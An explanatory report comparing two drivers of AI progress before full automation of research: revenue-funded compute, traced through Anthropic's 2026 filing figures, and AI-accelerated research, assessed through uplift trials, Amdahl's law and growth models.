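# Revenue-funded compute and AI-accelerated research: which drives AI progress before full automation

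## The two feedbacks and what they both increase

A company that builds large AI models can improve its next model by training it with more computing power or by finding methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. Earlier models now contribute to both. Customers pay to use a good model, and the company uses the revenue to buy chips. The same model also writes code and runs tests for the researchers working on its successor.

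In the revenue loop, better models earn more money, which pays for more computing power ("compute"), which makes better models. In the research loop, better models speed up their developer's own research, which makes better models. How fast AI will improve, and what could slow it, depends partly on which loop has the larger effect. A fall in sales or a shortage of chips directly slows the revenue loop, while the research loop can continue for a time in existing data centres.

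### The links of each loop at one company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has both loops. In its revenue loop, better models increase sales, sales fund more chips, more chips allow larger training runs, and those runs produce better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows the same loop as a graph, in which capabilities raise output, output pays for compute, and compute raises capabilities. Output can stand for a country's GDP or one AI firm's revenue, and the paper calls the one-firm version "self-evidently already occurring".

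AI companies still pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so revenue increases compute partly by leading investors to expect more revenue. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, against compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's October filing to sell shares.

In the research loop, a better Claude lets researchers do more research per month, which leads to better training methods and then to a better Claude. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes much of the coding), running them, and analysing the results. AI can help with any of these. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from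 chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents, which write and edit whole files on their own. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree.

Feedback of this kind is not new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design chips. METR (2026) notes that some writers use the common phrase "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model to its successors, while others reserve it for feedback that needs no people or that makes growth faster than exponential. It is more useful to know how strong a loop is than whether the phrase applies to it.

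Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along its links. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Suppose that a 1% better model raises revenue by 0.8%, that each 1% of revenue buys 1% more chips, and that each 1% of chips makes the model 1% better. The revenue loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8. If chips are scarce, so that 1% more revenue buys only 0.5% more of them, the strength halves to 0.4. Likewise, a large gain in coding speed adds little to the research loop's strength if faster coding barely raises the rate at which the company finds better methods.

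### Effective compute and the growth identity

To compare a loop that buys chips with a loop that improves methods, one needs a common unit. It rests on a few definitions.

Training compute is the computation a company uses for the final training of a model, experiment compute is what it uses to test research ideas, and inference compute is what it uses to run finished models for customers or its own staff. Experiments take a larger share than the public attention to giant training runs suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

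Software efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute produces with the methods available at the time. If a new method reaches the old result with half the training compute, software efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is an average of about 2.5-fold a year.

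Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company that doubles both has four times the effective compute. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add, provided that one counts growth in doublings (or in logarithms, which comes to the same thing):

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 and that methods for the main, early stage of training have improved about 3-fold a year. Using the lower compute figure, that is 2.0 doublings a year from compute and about 1.6 from software, so effective compute doubles 3.6 times a year, or grows 12-fold. Training compute supplies 56% of those doublings. But another estimate they cite, which covers every stage of building a model, puts software efficiency growth at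 10-fold a year, or 3.3 doublings, which reduces training compute's share to 38%. Whether compute or software contributes more therefore depends on the software figure, which researchers have not estimated to within a factor of three.

The two terms of the identity measure growth from all sources, including the two loops. People improved training methods long before AI could help, so only some of the growth in software efficiency comes from the research loop. Investors would have paid for some chips without any revenue, so only some of the growth in training compute comes from the revenue loop. The revenue loop also increases software efficiency, because revenue pays for the chips on which researchers test their ideas.

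Another difficulty is that the multiplication treats a better method as worth the same at every size of training run. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence from Gundlach and others that past improvements helped large runs much more than small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better methods add nothing until the company trains on more compute. In that case, the identity would credit software with some gains that could not have happened without the chips. However, developers had growing budgets and looked for methods that suit large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for and found different ones, so the history does not prove that better methods must always help large runs more.

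### Partial and full automation

Partial automation is the period in which AI does some but not all of the work of AI research. Full automation is the point at which AI can do all of it without humans, even if companies still employ human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues separate AI's ability to match human researchers at equal cost from what companies actually do, since a company might keep people on because of regulation or slow adoption.

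The period in between has no natural start or end. Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, proposes a test in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), which compares how much progress speeds up with 1% more AI workers and with 1% more human ones. The transition starts when the AI effect passes a tenth of the human effect and ends when it passes nine tenths, though Forethought calls these cut-offs arbitrary. Anthropic has not reached the end of the transition. Mowshowitz reads its filing as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan, which implies that the company has not closed it yet.

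As long as people do part of the work, their speed limits how fast the whole project can go. If AI did four fifths of a project instantly and the remaining fifth took people as long as before, the project would go only five times faster, however much the company spent on chips. Full automation removes that limit and also changes what money can buy.

The change shows up in an equation that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes over from the economics of growth:

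speed of software improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research labour, A is software efficiency, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β is above zero, because later improvements are harder to find than earlier ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed human staff, this rate falls as A rises, so a company has to keep adding labour to maintain it.

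Once AI does all the research, L changes from a number of people to C × A, where C is the compute devoted to research and A is how efficiently the AI uses it. Substituting this gives a growth rate of δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency now raises the growth rate, so progress speeds up even on a fixed stock of chips. Compute also now counts as labour, so revenue that used to buy chips for people to use now buys research labour, and doubling C multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Forethought expected the research workforce of a leading company to grow quickly from a few hundred people to the equivalent of millions.

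A ranking of the two loops under partial automation therefore does not carry over to full automation. Until then, the revenue loop adds research labour only on the tasks that AI can already do, whereas afterwards it adds labour on every research task. However, the equation overstates what this labour can achieve, because it has no separate term for experiment compute, and even a million automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas.

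### Three meanings of "contributes more"

People who disagree about which loop matters more are often measuring different things. One measure is each loop's share of a year's total progress, counted in doublings of effective compute. Another is each loop's share of any increase in the rate of progress. A third is how much slower progress would be if one loop were cut, after everything else had adjusted.

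A loop can lead on one of these and trail on another. Suppose that in both of two years the revenue loop adds 2.0 doublings of effective compute and human research adds 1.0, while the research loop goes from 0.2 to 1.0:

2.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 3.2, then 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 4.0

In the later year, the revenue loop supplies half of all progress and the research loop supplies a quarter, but all of the acceleration comes from the research loop.

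The progress lost by cutting a feedback can also differ from that feedback's direct share. Suppose that half of the 2.0 doublings from research, human and AI together, depended on experiments run on newly bought chips. Cutting the revenue loop would then remove 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 of the 4.0 doublings, or three quarters of all progress, although its direct share was only half. The loss also depends on how long after the cut it is measured. A company that lost its revenue today would still have the chips it had already paid for, whereas losing its coding agents would affect its researchers immediately.

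In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. As a share of total progress, AI's contribution would be about 40% if it had contributed nothing before, because the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that 2.

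The figure of two is uncertain, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. If the 80% is unchanged, AI help would supply 7% of total progress at the low end and 52% at the high end. Training compute that grows at a steady rate cannot explain an acceleration, but it may still account for a large part of the pace of progress.

### Forethought's three feedback loops

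Much of the writing on fast AI progress divides feedbacks differently. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sorts them by the kind of work AI takes over.

| Forethought's loop | What AI does | Main delay | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training algorithms, data and other methods | About three months to train a new model | The research loop |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | None |
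| Chip production | Together with robots, builds and runs chip factories | Years to build a factory | None, though it also ends in more chips |

The software loop closely matches the research loop, but the two differ in emphasis. Forethought's central example is a company that has fully automated its research and engineering, and much of its analysis is about whether progress would keep accelerating after that. The research loop already operates before full automation, for example when a coding agent saves one engineer an afternoon of work.

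The revenue loop has no counterpart in the table. In both of Forethought's chip loops, AI designs or makes chips, whereas in the revenue loop people can still do all of that work and AI only has to earn the money that pays them. The hardware loop in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is more similar, since more chips bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. The article, from a careers-advice organisation, gives the annual growth of leading AI companies as 3- to 4-fold for compute and 4- to 5-fold for revenue.

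Forethought touches on the revenue loop once, when it considers how training compute can grow before AI builds any factories. AI developers can take a larger share of the chips the world already makes, but only up to 100%. After that, extra revenue buys extra compute only as fast as chip makers can improve their designs or add factories.

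## From better models to revenue to more compute

To turn a better Claude into chips for training its successor, Anthropic has to sell access to the model, cover the cost of serving customers, have enough cash or credit, sign a contract with a supplier and wait for delivery. Each step takes time, and most of them reduce the money left for chips. Anthropic published figures for much of this process on October 26, 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public, and added its results for July to September a week later.

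### Sales

Anthropic's revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and about twelvefold in 2025, according to the yearly figures in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The table also includes the first half of 2026, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third quarter, from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

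| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the same period a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4-fold |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 12-fold |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 14-fold |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 12-fold |

The industry's revenue grew more slowly than Anthropic's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in early 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year. He found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold at the start of 2026. This growth sped up largely because Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, made up more of the total each year. Anthropic gained some of that revenue by taking market share, which the industry as a whole cannot do, so a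 better model raises one company's revenue proportionally more than the industry's.

Revenue also depends on what rivals release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a strong competing model from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several Claude models, and mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. Even so, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year.

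Sales are the fastest step in the loop. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so a customer who likes a new model can spend more on it at once. Anthropic (2026) announced a chip contract and said its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By September, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

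The same contracts let many customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic also estimates that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices reduced growth by about a tenth of what it would otherwise have been.

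### From sales to cash

Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which left a gross margin of about 85%. Kahn reports that this cost had risen by 135% in a year, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue was only $1.2 billion then, so the gross margin was roughly 12%. Each dollar of sales now leaves about seven times as much for everything else, including new chips. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of compute for research and development, but Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for all purposes was only $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs.

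Anthropic's total compute expense fell from about 200% of revenue to 55% in a year. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, the company attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that second-quarter operating expenses were $10.6 billion, including $5.6 billion for compute. The remaining $5.0 billion in non-compute expenses was 43% of revenue.

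| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half is weak evidence about the loop, because about $72 billion of it was a non-cash loss from the rising value of notes and other instruments that investors held. The company's cash flow in those six months was positive.

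### Investors' money

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still held $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received, before fees, another $91.6 billion from the public share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and an arm of TSMC. All seven companies sell chips, chip components or computing capacity.

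So far, this money has mattered more as security for contracts than as a way to pay bills. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies finance and build the capacity, which they can do because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

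Revenue also directly increases borrowing power. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in further financing, on conditions that include revenue targets, and can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses them. Amazon offers up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Broadcom offers up to $42 billion, which Zinner describes as a credit line for the rent on equipment that Broadcom leases to Anthropic. A better model that increases sales can therefore give Anthropic access to more money than the sales alone bring in.

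This link is less reliable than sales because it depends on other people's expectations. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing capacity, fell by more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue. If such companies can no longer borrow cheaply, an AI company with good sales may still find fewer data centres to rent.

### What the commitment figures count

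Press figures for what Anthropic has promised to spend on compute range from $276 billion to more than $900 billion. They differ because journalists added up different contracts and Anthropic kept signing new ones.

Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion includes $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027, and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's TPU chips that suppliers are to deliver between 2028 and 2031. It leaves out $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners provide buildings and power and Anthropic leases the computing equipment.

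Parekh (2026) and Kahn both give a figure of $750 billion but calculate it differently. In *AI*, a newsletter post about a draft of the filing, Parekh includes up to $150 billion of contracts still under negotiation. Kahn adds chip leases to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. These leases are probably the top estimate for the TPU chips and the Anthropic Direct rent, since adding those to $475 billion also gives $750 billion.

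| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases, including a cancellable contract at its maximum value (Kahn) |
| $542–567 billion | Contracts starting in 2026–27, plus estimated TPU capacity for 2028–31 (Forlini) |
| $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases (Kahn), or a draft total with deals under negotiation (Parekh) |
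| About $800 billion | A round total for the October filing (Mowshowitz) |
| $895 billion | Purchase commitments and leases signed up to the November 2 amendment (Rijo) |
| $901 billion | The same total in the November 10 amendment (EconoTimes) |

The last figure appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly half of it falls after 2030.

The smallest total is the firmest commitment. Anthropic owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), though it pays only as the suppliers deliver. By contrast, the contracts with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, have initial terms that end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore avoid paying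 most of that sum, but SpaceXAI could also withdraw the chips.

### From contract to working chips

The wait for chips depends mostly on whether the data centre already exists. Anthropic signed its SpaceXAI contracts between May and October 2026 and expected all the capacity by December, two to seven months after signing. The TPU capacity will not arrive before 2028. Construction delays are known to slow new data centres, so a company that wants chips soon has to compete for those already installed.

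Short-term compute costs more, and the $5.0 billion of it in the third quarter helped to reduce Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges, from 19% to 15%. Todd reports that the price of renting compute rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year. After a rise of that size, a company that spends 30% more on renting chips gets only as many as before.

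A company that takes the slow route risks ordering the wrong amount of capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. A company that plans this way will usually have less capacity than it could sell, which may be why it pays extra for short-term capacity.

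One turn of the loop can therefore take less than a year if the company rents existing chips at a high price, or several years if it waits for new data centres. In both cases, it then needs some months to train the next model.

### How much compute revenue can pay for

Within a year, Anthropic went from relying on investors for most of its compute to paying for nearly all of it from sales. In the first half of 2025, its compute cost twice its revenue, so sales could have covered at most half of it. A year later, revenue left $8.3 billion after all other costs, which covered 92% of the $8.9 billion compute expense. Cash flow was positive despite the operating loss because some of those other costs, such as pay in shares, used no cash.

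The contracts for future years make it depend on investors again, unless revenue grows. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, it would come to $67.8 billion a year. Other costs at their second-quarter pace would take $20 billion of that, leaving $47.8 billion a year for compute:

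first 12 months: 47.8 / 70.7 = 68% of what is due

to the end of 2030: (4.25 × 47.8) / 451.6 = 203 / 451.6 = 45%

Without growth, then, revenue would pay for a little under half of the compute already on order up to 2030, and the other $248 billion would have to come from investors and lenders. Anthropic has about enough to cover that, since its cash and credit in September plus the proceeds of the November share sales come to $264 billion before fees. But it would have almost nothing left for the $449 billion due after 2030 or for any new contracts.

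If revenue grew by just 12% a quarter, it would cover the first year's $70.7 billion without more money from investors. If other costs doubled, revenue would need to grow by about 21% a quarter. Both rates are well below the third quarter's 47%. Anthropic therefore looks likely to be able to pay for the chips it will receive in 2027, and investors are betting that revenue will keep growing for long enough to pay for the ones it will receive in the 2030s.

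### The strength of the loop

To find the strength of the revenue loop, one multiplies the elasticities along its links. Leaving out delays, four links are enough:

| Link | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to revenue | 0.64 | Industry trends |
| Revenue to compute spending | 0.5 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
| Compute spending to chips | 0.9 | An assumption that extra orders raise prices slightly |
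| Chips to effective compute | 1 | An assumption that the company divides its chips as before |

strength = 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.29

The value of 0.64 comes from 80,000 Hours' growth figures for the leading companies, whose midpoints are 1.8 doublings a year for compute and 2.2 for revenue. If methods also improve threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings, effective compute doubles 3.4 times a year, and 2.2 / 3.4 = 0.64. The value of 0.5 comes from Anthropic, whose revenue grew 14-fold (3.8 doublings) while its compute expense grew 3.8-fold (1.9 doublings).

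With a strength of 0.29, a company that received 10% more chips from outside the loop would gain about 2.9% more after one turn, 0.8% after the next, and so on, for a total of about 14% more chips. Below a strength of 1, the loop amplifies growth that comes from elsewhere, such as new methods or investors' money, but fades without it. Above 1, each turn adds more than the last, and the loop can sustain itself until something else limits it.

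The example probably understates the second link. Compute spending grew only half as fast as revenue because Anthropic had ordered its capacity before it knew how fast sales would grow, and it has since ordered more to catch up. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is more than three times the annual pace of compute spending in the second quarter of 2026. If spending eventually grows in proportion to revenue, the second elasticity is 1, the loop's strength doubles to 0.58, and the same 10% gift grows to about 24%. On these assumptions, the loop would sustain itself only if the elasticity of revenue were above 1.1 instead of 0.64.

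### Does doubling compute double revenue?

80,000 Hours argues that a company with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of its models, which should earn almost twice as much revenue. The company can also use twice as much compute for training, which makes each copy smarter, so customers will pay more for it. 80,000 Hours adds that each doubling of spending on chips has bought much more than a doubling of computing power, and concludes that this revenue loop has "stronger evidence behind it than the algorithmic one", in which AI speeds up AI research.

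The article cites as evidence that revenue has grown faster than compute. At the midpoints, revenue doubled 2.2 times while compute doubled 1.8 times, which gives an elasticity of 1.2, enough for a self-sustaining loop. But this calculation attributes all the revenue growth to chips. During the same years, better methods made the models more useful, and customers learned how to use them. The elasticity of 0.64 in the example comes from the same data, after dividing the revenue growth between chips and methods. At that elasticity, doubling the chips without improving methods would raise revenue by 56%. If methods improve tenfold a year, the higher of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite, the elasticity falls to 0.42 and doubling the chips raises revenue by only 34%.

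The causation also runs both ways. Companies buy more chips when their revenue grows, so the two would rise together even if extra chips earned little. Anthropic's own figures are an extreme case, with revenue quadrupling for each doubling of compute spending. That does not mean that doubling its chips would quadruple its sales again.

The claim about the price of chips is weaker still. 80,000 Hours estimates that each doubling of investment yields a roughly fivefold gain in computing power, based on a study of semiconductors by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. But the investment in that study is research effort over four decades. An AI company that doubles its chip order for next year pays mostly for manufacturing, at prices that were rising in early 2026.

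To sell twice as much, a company usually has to lower its price. If Anthropic doubled its capacity and had to cut prices by 20% to fill it, revenue would rise by 60%. In 2026 there was little sign of this problem, because AI companies were short of chips. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could serve from its long-term contracts, and it probably wouldn't have paid extra for short-term compute if it had expected to sell the output at a loss. During a shortage, 80,000 Hours' "almost twice" may be about right for the chips that serve customers. Anthropic's $2 of revenue per dollar of compute doesn't prove this, because it is an average over all its chips, and the next dollar may earn less.

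80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that competition between the leading companies could reduce revenue, but argues that there are few such companies and progress is fast, so they can charge high prices for products that cheaper rivals do not yet match. Anthropic's $600 million of price cuts and discounts is consistent with this argument, because it was small relative to the growth in usage. But the argument depends on continued fast progress. If models stopped improving, competitors would catch up and prices would fall just when the leading companies needed revenue to restart the loop.

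**Limited demand.** According to the same note, customers will value additional AI less as they use more of it, but AI is still too small a part of the economy for this to matter much. Todd makes a similar argument from the supply side. He estimates that all the world's compute could run the equivalent of only about 100 million workers with the abilities of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and he expects no large fall in their value over the next four years. The ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers supports both arguments.

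If Anthropic's compute spending grew 3.5-fold a year from its pace in the second quarter of 2026, it would reach $274 billion a year by mid-2028. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, the company would then need sales of about $500 billion a year, seven times its third-quarter pace. It would need those sales well before the total wage bill for work that AI can do became a ceiling on revenue. Cheaper chips would reduce these amounts, but demand may prove limited at $125 billion a quarter even if it looks unlimited at $17 billion.

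Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow, and in the third quarter growth slowed within three months. A stall in revenue would affect new orders long before it affected the chips in use, because suppliers would keep delivering capacity that Anthropic had already ordered. Anthropic would still have to pay for that capacity, so it would probably cut short-term compute, hiring and new contracts first. Higher revenue can add compute quickly through short-term rentals, but a stall would reduce the supply of chips only after some years.

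80,000 Hours is right that the evidence for the existence of a loop is better for revenue than for software. Anthropic's filing gives its sales, costs and contracts, so one can trace the money through each step of the loop, although the 2026 results are unaudited. For software, 80,000 Hours says the estimates leave open whether doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of algorithms. But the strength of the revenue loop depends on how much revenue an extra chip would bring in with methods unchanged, which company accounts don't report. Industry figures suggest that the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2, so the loop might add moderately to growth from other sources or sustain growth without them.

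## How much AI multiplies the work of researchers

The research loop begins when a better model helps researchers get more done. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful output of a company's researchers and engineers, so a team with an uplift of 2 finishes in one month what would take two without AI. Estimates range from slightly below 1, in a trial of software developers in early 2025, to about 4, in a poll of Anthropic's research staff a year later. They differ partly because models improved and partly because people measured different things.

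### Why speeding up one task speeds up the job by less

AI helps with some of a researcher's tasks far more than with others. If it makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week is 20 hours of coding, 8 hours of analysing results and 12 hours of other work, such as choosing ideas and talking to colleagues. An agent that makes coding ten times faster cuts the coding to 2 hours and the week's work to 22, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only make the researcher twice as fast.

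| What AI speeds up | Coding | Analysis | Everything else | Total | Speed-up | Limit if those tasks took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 h | 8 h | 12 h | 40 h | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coding, tenfold | 2 h | 8 h | 12 h | 22 h | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Analysis as well, fourfold | 2 h | 2 h | 12 h | 16 h | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Everything else as well, twofold | 2 h | 2 h | 6 h | 10 h | 4.0 | None |

The limit rises as AI takes on more tasks, and each new task increases the researcher's speed by more than it would have on its own. In this example, faster analysis saves six hours a week. That would make the researcher 18% faster without the coding agent (34 hours instead of 40), but 38% faster with it (16 hours instead of 22).

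To identify which tasks are still bottlenecks, Epoch AI, a research institute, lists more than sixty tasks in the work of a leading AI company and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same list to sort the output of the company's coding agents. In January 2026, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they also did much more technical support and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still very little of their output. At Anthropic, the bottleneck has partly moved to code review, because people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

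Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but people who get a faster tool also change what they do. They run extra checks, build tools they would otherwise have done without, and clean up old code. This extra work has value, though usually less per hour than what they did before. Timing a fixed list of tasks omits it, while counting output weights it the same as other work.

### Trials with software developers

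METR has run two randomised trials of AI's effect on programming speed. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

During 2025, many open-source developers began using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR therefore started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

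| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals in the second trial include no effect from AI. METR considers the data unreliable and the estimates probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI tended to be missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

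A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 26.4, which makes the developer 1.5 times as fast. If the developer withholds the three tasks with the largest savings, the trial shows a saving of only 10%.

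Agents also made it hard to record how long tasks took, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. For these reasons, the second trial cannot settle how large the uplift was, even among open-source developers in late 2025. The first trial had fewer such problems and remains good evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, but it is out of date as a measure of what AI did for researchers in 2026.

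### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their quality.

It also counts work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same argument more generally. Its author guessed that engineers would be less than twice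 as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value.

Kwa argued in July 2026 that the eightfold figure nonetheless implies an uplift above 2. The argument starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

The exponent β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI increases only code output, so research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

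If coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78. The law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code for each hour of other work. Under that assumption, Anthropic's staff would have needed at most twice as much code, because even instant coding could only have doubled the time they spent on other work. They merged eight times as much, so either the additional code is useful in itself or much of it is wasted.

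The usefulness of faster coding depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa tried a range of values and calculated for each how much coding must have sped up for output to rise eightfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
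| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

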